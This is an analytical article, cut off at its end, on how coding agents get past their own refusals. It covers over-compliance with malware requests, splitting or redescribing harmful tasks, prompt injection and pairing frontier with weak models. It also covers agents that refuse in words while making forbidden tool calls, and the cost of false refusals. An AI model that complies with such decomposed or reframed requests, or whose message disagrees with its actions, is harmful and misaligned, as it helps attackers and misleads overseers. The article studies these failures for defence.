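# Jailbreaks and over-compliance in coding agents: how harmful tasks get past refusals

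## Coding agents, refusals and jailbreaks

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and write files, run commands and work over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and the open-source OpenHands. Programmers use them to fix bugs, write tests and update old code, and security staff use them to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The same abilities could help someone write malware or break into another company's network, so developers train the models to decline harmful tasks. A refusal is a case where the model itself declines, not one where separate software blocks the task, even if the user sees much the same message.

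Coding agents that refuse a harmful task when someone states it plainly often carry it out when someone splits it into steps, places it inside a code project, or describes it as routine or authorised work. The reasons and the published rates both depend on how the agent runs and what researchers count.

### One task, pass by pass

The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, a standing set of instructions (the system prompt) and the loop that keeps the model going. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a failing test, and Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) lists the text the model receives at each point in OpenAI's Codex.

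Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test in a program that calculates delivery dates. Before that request, Codex inserts general instructions, a description of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions the programmer keeps on file, and the name of the current folder. The model can then produce a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it produces a call to run the tests.

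The harness runs the tests, adds the call and its output to the text, and sends all of it back to the model. On the second pass, the model receives everything it had before plus an error showing that the test expected 1 March but the program returned 30 February. The model may now write a short plan (Codex has a tool for recording one), which is also added to the text. It then calls a tool to open the file that handles dates. The third pass includes the contents of that file, and the model responds with an edit to one line. On the next pass, it calls a tool to run the tests again. They succeed, and the model writes a message about the leap-year rule it has corrected. The turn ends because the model makes no further tool call.

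Real tasks run longer, and Bolin says a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Near that limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic says its summaries keep the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, write the same loop in symbols. Let $W^{(\ell)}$ be the state of the project files at step $\ell$, $\gamma_\ell$ the tool the model picks and $x_\ell$ the arguments it supplies. The tool returns an observation

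$$o_\ell = \gamma_\ell(x_\ell; W^{(\ell)}),$$

and the files move to their next state,

$$W^{(\ell+1)} = \Phi(W^{(\ell)}, o_\ell),$$

where $\Phi$ leaves the files alone if the tool only reads. Opening the date file leaves $W$ unchanged; the edit changes it. The notation helps with harmful tasks as well, because the damage sits in $W$ or in what the commands did elsewhere, while a refusal sits in the message to the user. An agent can end with a disapproving message and still have written the malicious file three steps earlier.

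This basic loop has no separate step for judging whether the task is acceptable. The model refuses by writing an ordinary message instead of a tool call, and it chooses between the two again on every pass. It can base that choice only on the accumulated text. If a programmer asks for a scan of a server, nothing in the loop checks whether the server's owner agreed to it.

### How developers train refusals

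After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. They usually start with examples of harmful requests paired with the answers they want, often polite refusals. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring model rates them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The scoring model can learn to predict which of two answers people prefer, or its scores can be based on a written policy.

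Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the policy version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. To make a worked example, they attach the relevant safety policy to a request, have a reasoning model think it through and answer, and discard the result if a second model judges it unsafe. They then train the new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to reason from the policy without being shown it.

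In the reinforcement learning stage, two scoring models rate each answer between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness ($h$) and one for safety ($s$), and the reward is the product $r = h \cdot s$. In an invented example, a complete answer to a forbidden request has $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might have $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that gives reasons and offers a safe alternative might get 0.5, so training favours it. OpenAI's earlier models, including o3, had learned to either comply or refuse depending on the intent a request implied, which made the result sensitive to wording.

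In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found the newer method safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. This is decent evidence about chat, but the test prompts came from ChatGPT and the graders scored the model's response, whereas a coding agent's main product is often the code it writes.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers codex-1, the model behind the company's May 2025 cloud coding agent. OpenAI found that its existing chat training already led the model to refuse related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. Malware needed further training, so OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy and generated artificial requests, code snippets and project set-ups to train on. It also trained the model to handle dual-use work "without excessive refusal or hedging",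 since legitimate work on an operating system's kernel can involve techniques that malware also uses.

A second pressure toward compliance comes from the training that makes coding agents commercially useful, which also rewards them for carrying on with a task. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks to train codex-1 to follow instructions precisely and keep running tests until they pass. An agent that stops to question every ambiguous task is a poor product, and customers can switch to another one.

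By February 2026 OpenAI had divided security work into bands, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company trained that model to help fully with low-risk dual-use requests, to withhold the riskiest details on high-risk ones, and to refuse harmful actions such as credential theft or destruction on other people's systems. Much security work is therefore permitted by design, and an outside test that counts all of it as harmful will record failures where OpenAI intended the model to help. Whether an action is forbidden also depends partly on authorisation, which is a matter of contracts and consent, so the code can look the same with or without it.

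### Who means harm

Researchers and journalists use "jailbreak" for several different events. It is clearer to sort them by who has the harmful purpose.

In a strict jailbreak, the user wants something harmful, expects the model's training to make it refuse, and designs the input to avoid that refusal. OpenAI's codex-1 document similarly defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that deliberately try to get around a model's refusals.

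Agents often do harmful things simply because the user asks. Saha and colleagues gave agents working in an empty folder 182 written requests for malicious programs. They used no jailbreak technique, although some of the requests avoided openly malicious words. OpenHands complied with about 33% of the requests when it ran on GPT-4.1 and about 78% when it ran on DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025. Saha and colleagues call these cases jailbreaks too, but a better term is over-compliance, which means carrying out a harmful instruction that the agent had grounds to question, whether or not anyone tried to trick it. The distinction matters for remedies because making an agent better at resisting tricks won't stop it from complying with harmful requests that don't involve any.

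In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a downloaded project. The victim is the user, who may lose private data after asking for an innocent bug fix. OpenAI treats this as a separate risk from misuse by users and trains for it separately, by teaching the model to rank instructions by their source. An agent should decline a malicious user's task, but when it encounters an injection, it should ignore the planted text and finish the task it was given.

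A user who puts half-written malware in a folder and asks the agent to complete it is misusing the agent, even though the evidence is in a file, so the location of the harmful material does not settle which case it is. Agents can also act harmfully when no one intends harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI aimed its safety work on the Astra model at both malicious users and unauthorised actions the model takes on its own. Refusal training addresses the malicious users.

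### What stands around a refusal

Developers combine refusals with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals alongside safety classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Account monitoring adds up suspicious activity over time, so the developer can warn, restrict or ban a user whose requests each looked tolerable on their own. Access limits reserve the most dangerous abilities for selected people. For example, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Sandboxing confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment, often without internet access and with write access to only one project.

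Not all of these layers have to recognise an attack to stop it. A sandbox without network access blocks an attack on a remote server however the request is worded, while a classifier has to recognise the attack from text, much as the model does. The layers also make test results harder to interpret. Testing a bare model in an open-source harness measures refusal, while testing the finished product measures the whole stack. For instance, Claude Code's "auto" mode has a classifier that reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so an attack that fails there may have been blocked without the model refusing.

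### Three rates and what they leave out

The refusal rate is the share of test tasks that the agent explicitly declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test tasks where the outcome meets the study's own definition of success. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent declines. The table gives invented results for three agents, each with 100 harmful and 100 legitimate tasks.

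| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks: declined | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful tasks: tried, but no working harmful result | 2 | 35 | 5 |
| Harmful tasks: harmful result achieved | 8 | 5 | 35 |
| Legitimate tasks: declined | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Legitimate tasks: tried and failed | 5 | 47 | 7 |
| Legitimate tasks: completed | 55 | 50 | 90 |

Agent A refuses the most harmful tasks, at 90%, but it also turns away 40% of honest users. Agents B and C both refuse 60% of harmful tasks, but the attack success rate is 5% for B and 35% for C. Agent B has the lowest attack success rate of all, mostly because it is not very capable. The lower rows show that it also fails at nearly half of the tasks it attempts for honest users. A more capable model in the same harness could quickly make agent B harmful.

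False refusals matter more in real traffic than a balanced table suggests. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 tasks are harmful. Agent C would decline 60 harmful tasks and about 3,000 legitimate ones, so 98% of its refusals would be mistakes, even though its false refusal rate is only 3%. Agent A would decline 90 harmful tasks and almost 40,000 legitimate ones, which is too many for any company to be able to sell it.

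Developers seldom publish refusal rates with the other figures needed to interpret them. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that codex-1 refused 97% of tasks in an artificial malware test and 98% in a smaller set by its policy experts, but it gave no false refusal rate. The artificial test included ambiguous and dual-use prompts, so some of the refusals in the 97% may have been errors.

"Success" is just as slippery. Saha and colleagues apply successively stricter conditions to the same runs. With $S$ the set of tasks, $C$ those where the agent complied and $H$ those where the product was harmful, they compute

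$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{|C|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{|C \cap H|}{|S|},$$

and then ask whether the harmful code is free of syntax errors and whether it runs to the end. In one test they gave OpenHands, running on Llama-3.1-70B, malicious projects with one missing function to fill in. It complied in 85% of cases. A judging model rated the product harmful in 45%, the code passed the syntax check in 36%, and it ran in 20%. A headline writer could pick any of the four.

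Comparisons between studies are harder still. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen public sets of malicious coding requests, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and concluded that refusal rates from different sets measure different things. Ten of the thirteen used only single requests with single answers, which leaves out most of the loop described above. The paper also separates refusal tests from "code security" tests. The latter give a model innocent programming tasks and check its code for accidental weaknesses, so a model can do well on them and still write ransomware on request.

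Saha and colleagues ran each task once, but a real user can try again. If attempts were independent (they are not quite), an agent that declined 90% of the time would let through at least one of ten attempts with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

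## Why dividing or redescribing a task can defeat a refusal

A coding agent will probably refuse a user who tells it to steal a company's customer records. But the same user could ask for a script that exports a database table, then start a new session and ask for a script that uploads a file to a server. Programmers ask for both every day, and neither session contains any sign of theft. Another user might ask the agent to fill in one function of a half-written program whose comments explain that it records victims' keystrokes. In this case, an agent that complies has evidence of the harm in its context window.

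The agent that wrote the export script lacked the information that would have revealed the harm, while the agent that finished the keystroke recorder had that information and did not act on it. The two cases can usually be distinguished by asking whether a competent person who saw only what the agent saw would have declined. A freelance programmer would write the export script without hesitation, but most would refuse to finish the keystroke recorder.

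The check is imprecise because agents can look for information they weren't given. A careful freelancer reads an unfamiliar script before running it, so an agent that runs one unread has little excuse. Some redescribed tasks could fool a competent person too. Such a person might well accept a user's claim to own a server if nothing contradicts it. But if a user describes the keystroke recorder as routine maintenance, the comments in the file still show what it is.

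The two problems need different remedies. When a model lacks information, training it to refuse more readily does little except increase false refusals. Adding context helps little if the model ignores the context it already has.

### What a single step can reveal

Missing information puts a hard limit on any rule that judges one step at a time, whether it is a model's trained judgement, a classifier or a person. Let $x$ be all the information available to the rule about a step, including what the user says about its purpose. Let $A(x)$ be the share of attackers' steps that look like $x$, and $L(x)$ the share of legitimate users' steps that do. The rule refuses such a step with probability $r(x)$. Its catch rate $C$ is the share of attackers' steps it refuses. Its false refusal rate $F$, counted here per step rather than per task, is the share of legitimate users' steps it refuses.

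The total variation distance between $A$ and $L$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set of steps $S$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,L) = \max_S \,[A(S) - L(S)].$$

It is 0 if attackers' steps look exactly like everyone else's and 1 if the two never overlap. The limit is $C - F \le \mathrm{TV}(A,L)$, and the proof takes two lines:

$$C - F = \sum_x r(x)\,[A(x) - L(x)]$$
$$\le \sum_{x:\,A(x)>L(x)} [A(x) - L(x)] = \mathrm{TV}(A,L).$$

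The second line drops the negative terms, which can only raise the sum, and replaces $r(x)$ with 1, its largest possible value.

Here is an invented example in which attackers have divided their tasks into ordinary-looking steps.

| Kind of step | Attackers | Legitimate users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit ordinary code | 50% | 62% | −12 |
| Query a database | 25% | 22% | +3 |
| Scan a network | 15% | 10% | +5 |
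| Read stored passwords | 10% | 6% | +4 |

The positive differences add up to 12 points, so the distance is 0.12. A rule that refuses everything in the last three rows reaches the limit, but it catches 50% of attackers' steps and refuses 38% of legitimate ones, which would ruin the product. If the developer tolerates a false refusal rate of 3%, the catch rate can be at most 15% under the limit. The best available rule refuses half of the password steps and catches only 5% of attackers' steps.

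If attackers instead state the whole task, and 90% of their requests fall into a category that makes up 0.1% of legitimate requests, a rule against that category can catch those requests while wrongly refusing only one legitimate request in 1,000.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives the exact trade-off between stopping attackers and blocking legitimate users for software that blocks an agent's actions, and the same mathematics applies to refusals. The best rule ranks steps by how much more common they are among attackers than among legitimate users, then refuses steps starting from the top of the ranking. No other rule or combination of rules does better with the same information, so a bigger model or a second opinion on the same text cannot beat it. Extra information never worsens the best trade-off, but it does not always improve it.

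Ray's result assumes that the steps stay the same whatever the rule does, but a real attacker who meets a refusal can replace the step with something closer to ordinary work, which shrinks the distance. Attackers can also change how they describe a task. Once they claim that a test is authorised as often as security staff do, the claim no longer distinguishes the two groups, though a credential that the developer has verified still would.

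The chance of at least one refusal grows with the number of steps. If a model refuses 5% of the steps in an attack and 3% of the steps in a legitimate task, and the steps are independent, about 26% of six-step attacks and 17% of six-step legitimate tasks would meet at least one refusal. That gap is wider than the gap for one step, but the attacker can reword the refused step and continue.

### Who does the harmful part

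If every step that reaches the agent is harmless, the harm has to come from somewhere else. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argue that it can come from a second, weaker model. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but malicious one. An attacker can give the difficult part to a frontier model, which is capable but refuses malicious work, and the easy part to a weak open model, which rarely refuses.

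In Jones and colleagues' formal version, the attacker has a set of models and a test that any output passes or fails, such as "this is working malware". On each turn, the attacker looks at everything so far, picks a model and a prompt, and receives an output. The attacker wins if an output passes the test within a fixed number of turns. The attacker must also be limited in some way, they add, because someone who can write the malware alone gains nothing from any model. They think this describes attackers who need to automate the misuse and attackers who need work beyond human ability.

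One experiment tested the idea on 300 requests for programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none, because it refused. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on 2%, or 3% when it handled both parts separately. Together the two models succeeded on 43%, and Claude wrote nothing harmful. In a second experiment with 130 hacking scripts, the open model Mixtral succeeded on 11% alone and 22% with help from Claude 3 Opus.

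The 43% comes from the pair with the largest gain. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while Mixtral went from 25% to 31%. GPT-4 judged success, and Claude 3 Opus had written the test questions. All of these models are old, and as weak models improve, attackers have less need of the frontier model for any given task. I would not apply the percentages to current agents, but the argument still applies because it doesn't depend on any failure by the frontier model. Jones and colleagues conclude that this kind of misuse would persist even if nobody could jailbreak the frontier model.

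### Harmless answers that add up

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, reach a similar conclusion with a single victim model. They distinguish a "security adversary", who wants the model to produce a specific forbidden output and either gets it or doesn't, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to learn something forbidden and may get a little help from each permitted answer. Filters that check outputs one at a time address the security adversary.

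To measure the help, they look at how confident the adversary is in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If that confidence is $p_0$ before the exchange and $p_1$ after it, the leakage is

$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, because the adversary still doesn't know the answer.

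Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a defence guarantees that no single answer leaks more than $\varepsilon$ on average, the leakage over $k$ separate questions is at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. If that term is zero and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, forty questions could leak up to 2, as much as the jump from 10% to 90%. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker would reach this upper bound, but a per-answer limit that sounds strict can still give only a weak guarantee over many questions.

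A tighter limit on leakage makes the model less useful to honest users. One defence returns the model's real answer only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. If the worst single answer could leak 0.5, then limiting each answer to 0.05 means giving the real answer one time in ten, and limiting the total for forty questions to 0.05 means giving it one time in 400. A more general theorem shows that, for any defence of this type, the loss to honest users depends on how much their questions overlap with an attacker's, so defensive security staff would lose the most.

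In experiments on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, dividing the question leaked more information than a standard jailbreak in all four comparisons, although one of the differences could easily be due to chance. Dividing the question also set off the safety filter less often.

The measure fits questions better than code. A person who assembles an attack tool from forty harmless functions may learn nothing, because the progress accumulates in the project files. As far as I can tell, nobody has an equally simple measure of that progress, so the theorem is best read as an analogy for coding agents.

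### Trained to help, trained to refuse

A model's failure to use information it has is a different sort of problem, because a better model could in principle avoid it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still start from.

*Competing objectives* are conflicts between the goals a model is trained to meet, which include continuing text plausibly, following instructions and avoiding harm. An input can make refusing look like a failure to follow instructions. *Mismatched generalisation* occurs because a model learns its abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers. The model may therefore interpret and carry out a request in an unfamiliar form that doesn't trigger its trained refusal.

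Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. For every request, at least one of 28 jailbreak methods, most of them built on the two ideas, worked on each model. Their control tests are better evidence for the explanation. When they changed an instruction so that it no longer conflicted with refusing, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% in one case and from 25% to zero in another.

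They also argued that scale alone would not help and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from requests in an unusual encoding only because it mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4 understood them and answered about a third. They admitted that their evidence was indirect, since they could not see how the companies had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a "prominent hypothesis".

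Both ideas apply to coding agents. Training that rewards an agent for continuing until the tests pass gives it an objective that competes with refusing. OpenAI's newer scoring method should ease this conflict, but only in the safety stage of training. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) used mismatched generalisation to explain why dividing a request within one conversation worked, arguing that safety training at the time included few long dialogues.

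The best recent evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and infrastructure. They counted 219 runs in which a model both refused in words and made a forbidden call, even though the system prompt told it to check authorisation before every call. Their design allows at most about 4,500 runs with harmful requests under that prompt, so this happened in at least about one in twenty of them.

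They score only the final message, after the tool calls end, so in some of the 219 cases the model may have fetched private data, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. A late refusal still helps there, but it helps much less when a coding agent has already deleted something.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts and five models. In the worst case, 66% of a model's chat refusals did not carry over to tool use. The internal signal that accompanies chat refusals was weaker during tool selection in four of the five models. Restoring it eliminated only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so a weakened refusal signal is at most part of the explanation. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which training on written refusals carried over to tool calls for three combinations of model and training method. In other models,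 the same training reduced or eliminated tool calls for legitimate requests.

### Refusals in the opening words

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training "shallow" if it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

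To measure this, they compared a safety-trained model with its untrained base version on the same harmful answers. At position $k$, given a request $q$ and the answer so far $y_{<k}$, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid q, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid q, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, y_{<k})},$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens and $\pi$ gives the probability that each model assigns to them. For the Llama 2 and Gemma models that they tested, $D_k$ was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Past the opening, the trained model behaved much like the untrained one.

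Two further experiments support this. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues began its answers with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When they began a safety-trained model's answers with enough harmful text, the rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

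This happens because the model rarely sees a response recover from a harmful opening during training. People who write example refusals don't start to help with a crime and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no practice at recovering from one. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and turn into refusals, the model resisted several common attacks better.

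This may also apply to agents, because by its fortieth pass an agent has a context full of its own compliant actions, much like an answer that has already started. That is an inference, since Qi and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter chat models on single answers. It is also complicated by a result on coding agents. Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside an agent raised attack success 1.6 times on average, and in their logs, agents refused at first and then reversed themselves during planning and tool use. An opening refusal tends to keep the rest of a single chat answer safe, but an agent can reverse its refusal because the model chooses again on the next pass.

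Later work has narrowed the claim. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts the evidence for selected models but warns that it doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces shallowness to a model's general tendency to continue as it began, and suggests that weaknesses extend beyond the opening tokens. Shallowness also isn't inevitable. When *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment before deciding, the effect of training spread across the assessment.

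### Recognising harm and complying anyway

The strongest evidence that unused information is a separate cause comes from models' internal activity. By comparing this activity on harmful and harmless requests, researchers can find a pattern, or "direction", that distinguishes the two. They can do the same for refused and accepted requests.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as two different patterns, which appear at different points in the text. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern largely intact. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found something similar in several reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Their refusal signal was strong in the middle of the reasoning and dropped sharply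 just before the answer.

This is what one would expect if information about the harm had reached the model and something later had overridden it. But a pattern that tracks harmfulness in a test set could partly track vocabulary. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that safety training often teaches a model to react to words such as "exploit" and "vulnerability", because they are easier to learn to recognize than actual harm. That would explain why harmful tasks in bland language get through while legitimate security tasks with alarming words get refused. The paper supports this mechanism with a simplified mathematical model, so I consider it plausible but not established.

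*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) gives more direct evidence that refusals depend little on reasoning. When the researchers disabled the neurons most important for reasoning, the model reasoned much worse but refused about as often as before. They also found cases where the model reasoned correctly about a request but still gave an unsafe answer.

### When the assumptions fail

The argument that dividing a task defeats refusals because the agent lacks information depends on three assumptions: the agent keeps no memory across sessions, each step is truly harmless on its own, and the attacker can plan the whole task.

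If the agent has memory, the same inequality applies to whole histories, and the distance can be far larger. Suppose half of legitimate sessions consist of two reads of customer records, and the other half of two uploads to outside servers. Attackers do one of each. Single steps then look identical for both groups, with a distance of 0, while whole sessions never overlap, with a distance of 1. Real users don't follow such neat patterns, but the example shows why monitors that read whole sequences can in principle catch attacks that a step-by-step rule cannot. When dividing a task within a single session works, the agent has usually failed to use information it had, unless the harness dropped the revealing part when summarising the session. Project files can also carry evidence from one session to the next. Memory tied to one account is easier to evade, because an attacker can switch accounts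 or use several companies' models.

How harmless each step looks depends partly on how well the attacker divides the task. In the DecompBench test in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), three safety classifiers each labelled about 97% of single steps benign when shown them without context. If a step is openly harmful, the model can refuse it, and the attacker must then do that step alone or find a model that will. Some harm is also hard to divide into harmless steps. A command that destroys another company's backups does its damage when it runs, however innocent the earlier steps were, although the agent may not know whose backups they are.

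An attacker who can't plan the whole task has to ask for a plan, and that request reveals the aim. This protects against novices more than experts, and it may not last, because a novice might get the plan from a small model. Glukhov and colleagues used models of only 7 and 8 billion parameters to divide exam questions, though planning a long intrusion is much harder. An attacker who can do every step unaided gains only speed and scale from the agent. Dividing a task therefore helps most when the attacker understands what an attack requires but lacks the skill or time to carry it out.

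## Tests of harmful coding requests, with and without existing code

Researchers can test how often agents ignore evidence of harm by giving them harmful requests with and without existing malicious code. The most thorough test so far is JAWS-Bench (Jailbreaks Across WorkSpaces), which Saha and colleagues published in October 2025 and later revised. On average, agents did more harm when the malicious code was already there, although part of the increase comes from the test's design.

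### Earlier tests

JAWS-Bench takes much of its material from *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), which asked eleven models for malicious code. On average, the models refused 40% of text-only requests but only 12% of requests to complete or translate malicious code included in the prompt. Existing code therefore lowered refusal rates even when the models had no tools or agent loop.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared models with agents in *RedCode*. GPT-4 refused 14% of their 160 malware requests when it worked alone and 11% as an agent that could compile and revise its code, a difference of four requests. The agent could also see the grading model's score after each attempt, which would not happen in ordinary use.

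MalwareBench (2025) tested deliberate jailbreaks on 29 models. Young and Moody report that the average refusal rate fell from 61% to 40% when the requests used jailbreak techniques.

### Three workspaces

JAWS-Bench varies how much code the attacker supplies. In the empty workspace, the agent receives an empty folder and one of 182 written requests from RMCBench. In the single-file workspace, it receives one of 100 malicious files with a gap to fill. These files also come from RMCBench, which collected them from public code repositories. Most of the gaps are a few lines long, and a comment usually explains what the missing code should do.

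In the multi-file workspace, the agent receives a malicious project with the body of one function removed. Saha and colleagues generated 182 such projects by giving the written requests to an open model modified not to refuse. They kept the 180 that passed an automated code analysis, a malware service's assessment and their own manual check.

The three workspaces are meant to represent a naive, a capable and an expert attacker. But the expert's project came from an unrestricted model that had already written the missing function, so this attacker would gain nothing from the agent. JAWS-Bench tests whether an agent will help with malware, but is a much weaker measure of how useful that help would be.

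Most of the experiments used OpenHands in unattended mode, with a limit of 100 steps and restricted network access. The seven models in the main tests date from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, o1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Mistral Large 2.1, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3 8B. Their results are weak evidence about how often current agents refuse. Developers publish their own refusal figures for those agents.

### From compliance to running code

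Saha and colleagues score every run on four cumulative measures. The first two are the compliance rate, $|C|/|S|$, and the attack success rate, $|C \cap H|/|S|$. Let $P$ be the tasks where the code parses, meaning that it has no syntax errors, and $R$ those where it runs to the end without an error. The other two measures are

$$\frac{|C \cap H \cap P|}{|S|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|C \cap H \cap P \cap R|}{|S|}.$$

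All four have the same denominator, so each can only be equal to or lower than the one before it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged compliance and harm from the final contents of the folder. Standard parsing tools checked the syntax. A separate agent, which could not edit the code, then worked out how to start each program and ran it in an isolated container.

| Workspace | Complied | Harmful | Harmful and parses | Harmful and runs |
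|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| Single file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Multiple files | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

Saha and colleagues give 75% and 32% for the multi-file workspace in their abstract, but their detailed results average 74% and 31%. The averages for the empty workspace seem to include Llama 3 8B, which is missing from the other two rows. Without that model, attack success in the empty workspace is 54%, so the increase from adding code is slightly larger than it appears in the table.

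Attack success for individual models varied much more than the averages.

| Model | Empty | Single file | Multiple files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 88% | 91% |
| o1 | 23% | 53% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 94% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 74% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 53% | 45% |

The three models with the lowest rates in the empty workspace (o1, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B) had the largest increases. GPT-4.1 would look fairly safe to anyone who tested it only with written requests.

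Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B did less harm when they had a file to complete. Saha and colleagues think this was because those models struggled to fill the gap correctly, not because they were more cautious. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the judge counts an empty folder, or a file with the gap still in it, as a refusal. An agent that tried to finish the malware and failed can therefore get the same label as one that declined. For the same reason, subtracting the compliance rate from 100% doesn't give the share of tasks that an agent explicitly declined.

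### Why the single-file code rarely ran

Agents complied with 78% of single-file tasks, but only 4% of all single-file tasks produced harmful code that ran. The logs show that agents had trouble with the editing tool, which required them to specify the exact text to replace when filling a gap. In about half of the runs, the tool failed to find that text at least once. In about 11% of runs, the agent never recovered and either gave up or edited the file incorrectly.

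Other files failed because they imported missing code or had no entry point. The original files may also have contributed, since even a complete program from a public repository may not run in a new environment. The multi-file projects were easier to run because Saha and colleagues had asked for deployable programs with an entry point and build instructions.

The figure is therefore low mostly because of editing failures and missing parts. Treating it as a safety margin would be a mistake, because a better editing tool would remove some of the failures and an attacker who can program could fix others by hand.

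A program can run without an error and still fail to do the intended damage. Conversely, a program that needs to contact a remote server might fail under restricted network access but work elsewhere. How often the code ran also varied with the type of malware. Agents produced harmful code for 61% of adware tasks, and it ran in 56%. For rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence deep in a system, the figures were 64% and 27%.

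### How much the existing code explains

Saha and colleagues suggest that existing code lowers refusals because it makes the task look like ordinary code completion. This is plausible. Mismatched generalisation could explain the drop in refusals if safety training included fewer half-written files than written requests.

But the workspaces also differ in the size of the task and in how the judge defines harm. In the empty workspace, the agent has to write a whole program, while in the others it adds a few lines or one function. When the agent starts with malicious code, the judge counts any completion as harmful, even if the added lines would be harmless elsewhere. That rule is reasonable, since the result is a finished piece of malware, but it means that almost any compliance counts as harmful.

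The change of definition can't explain the whole increase. GPT-4.1's compliance rate, which doesn't depend on the definition of harm, rose from 33% in the empty workspace to 97% in the multi-file one. The multi-file projects also came from the same requests as the empty-workspace tasks, so the malicious aims were similar. The smaller job in the multi-file workspace might still account for some of the rise. Researchers could test this by asking for the same single function with and without the surrounding project.

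RMCBench points the same way, although it isn't independent confirmation, because JAWS-Bench reuses its requests and files.

### Open and indirect wording

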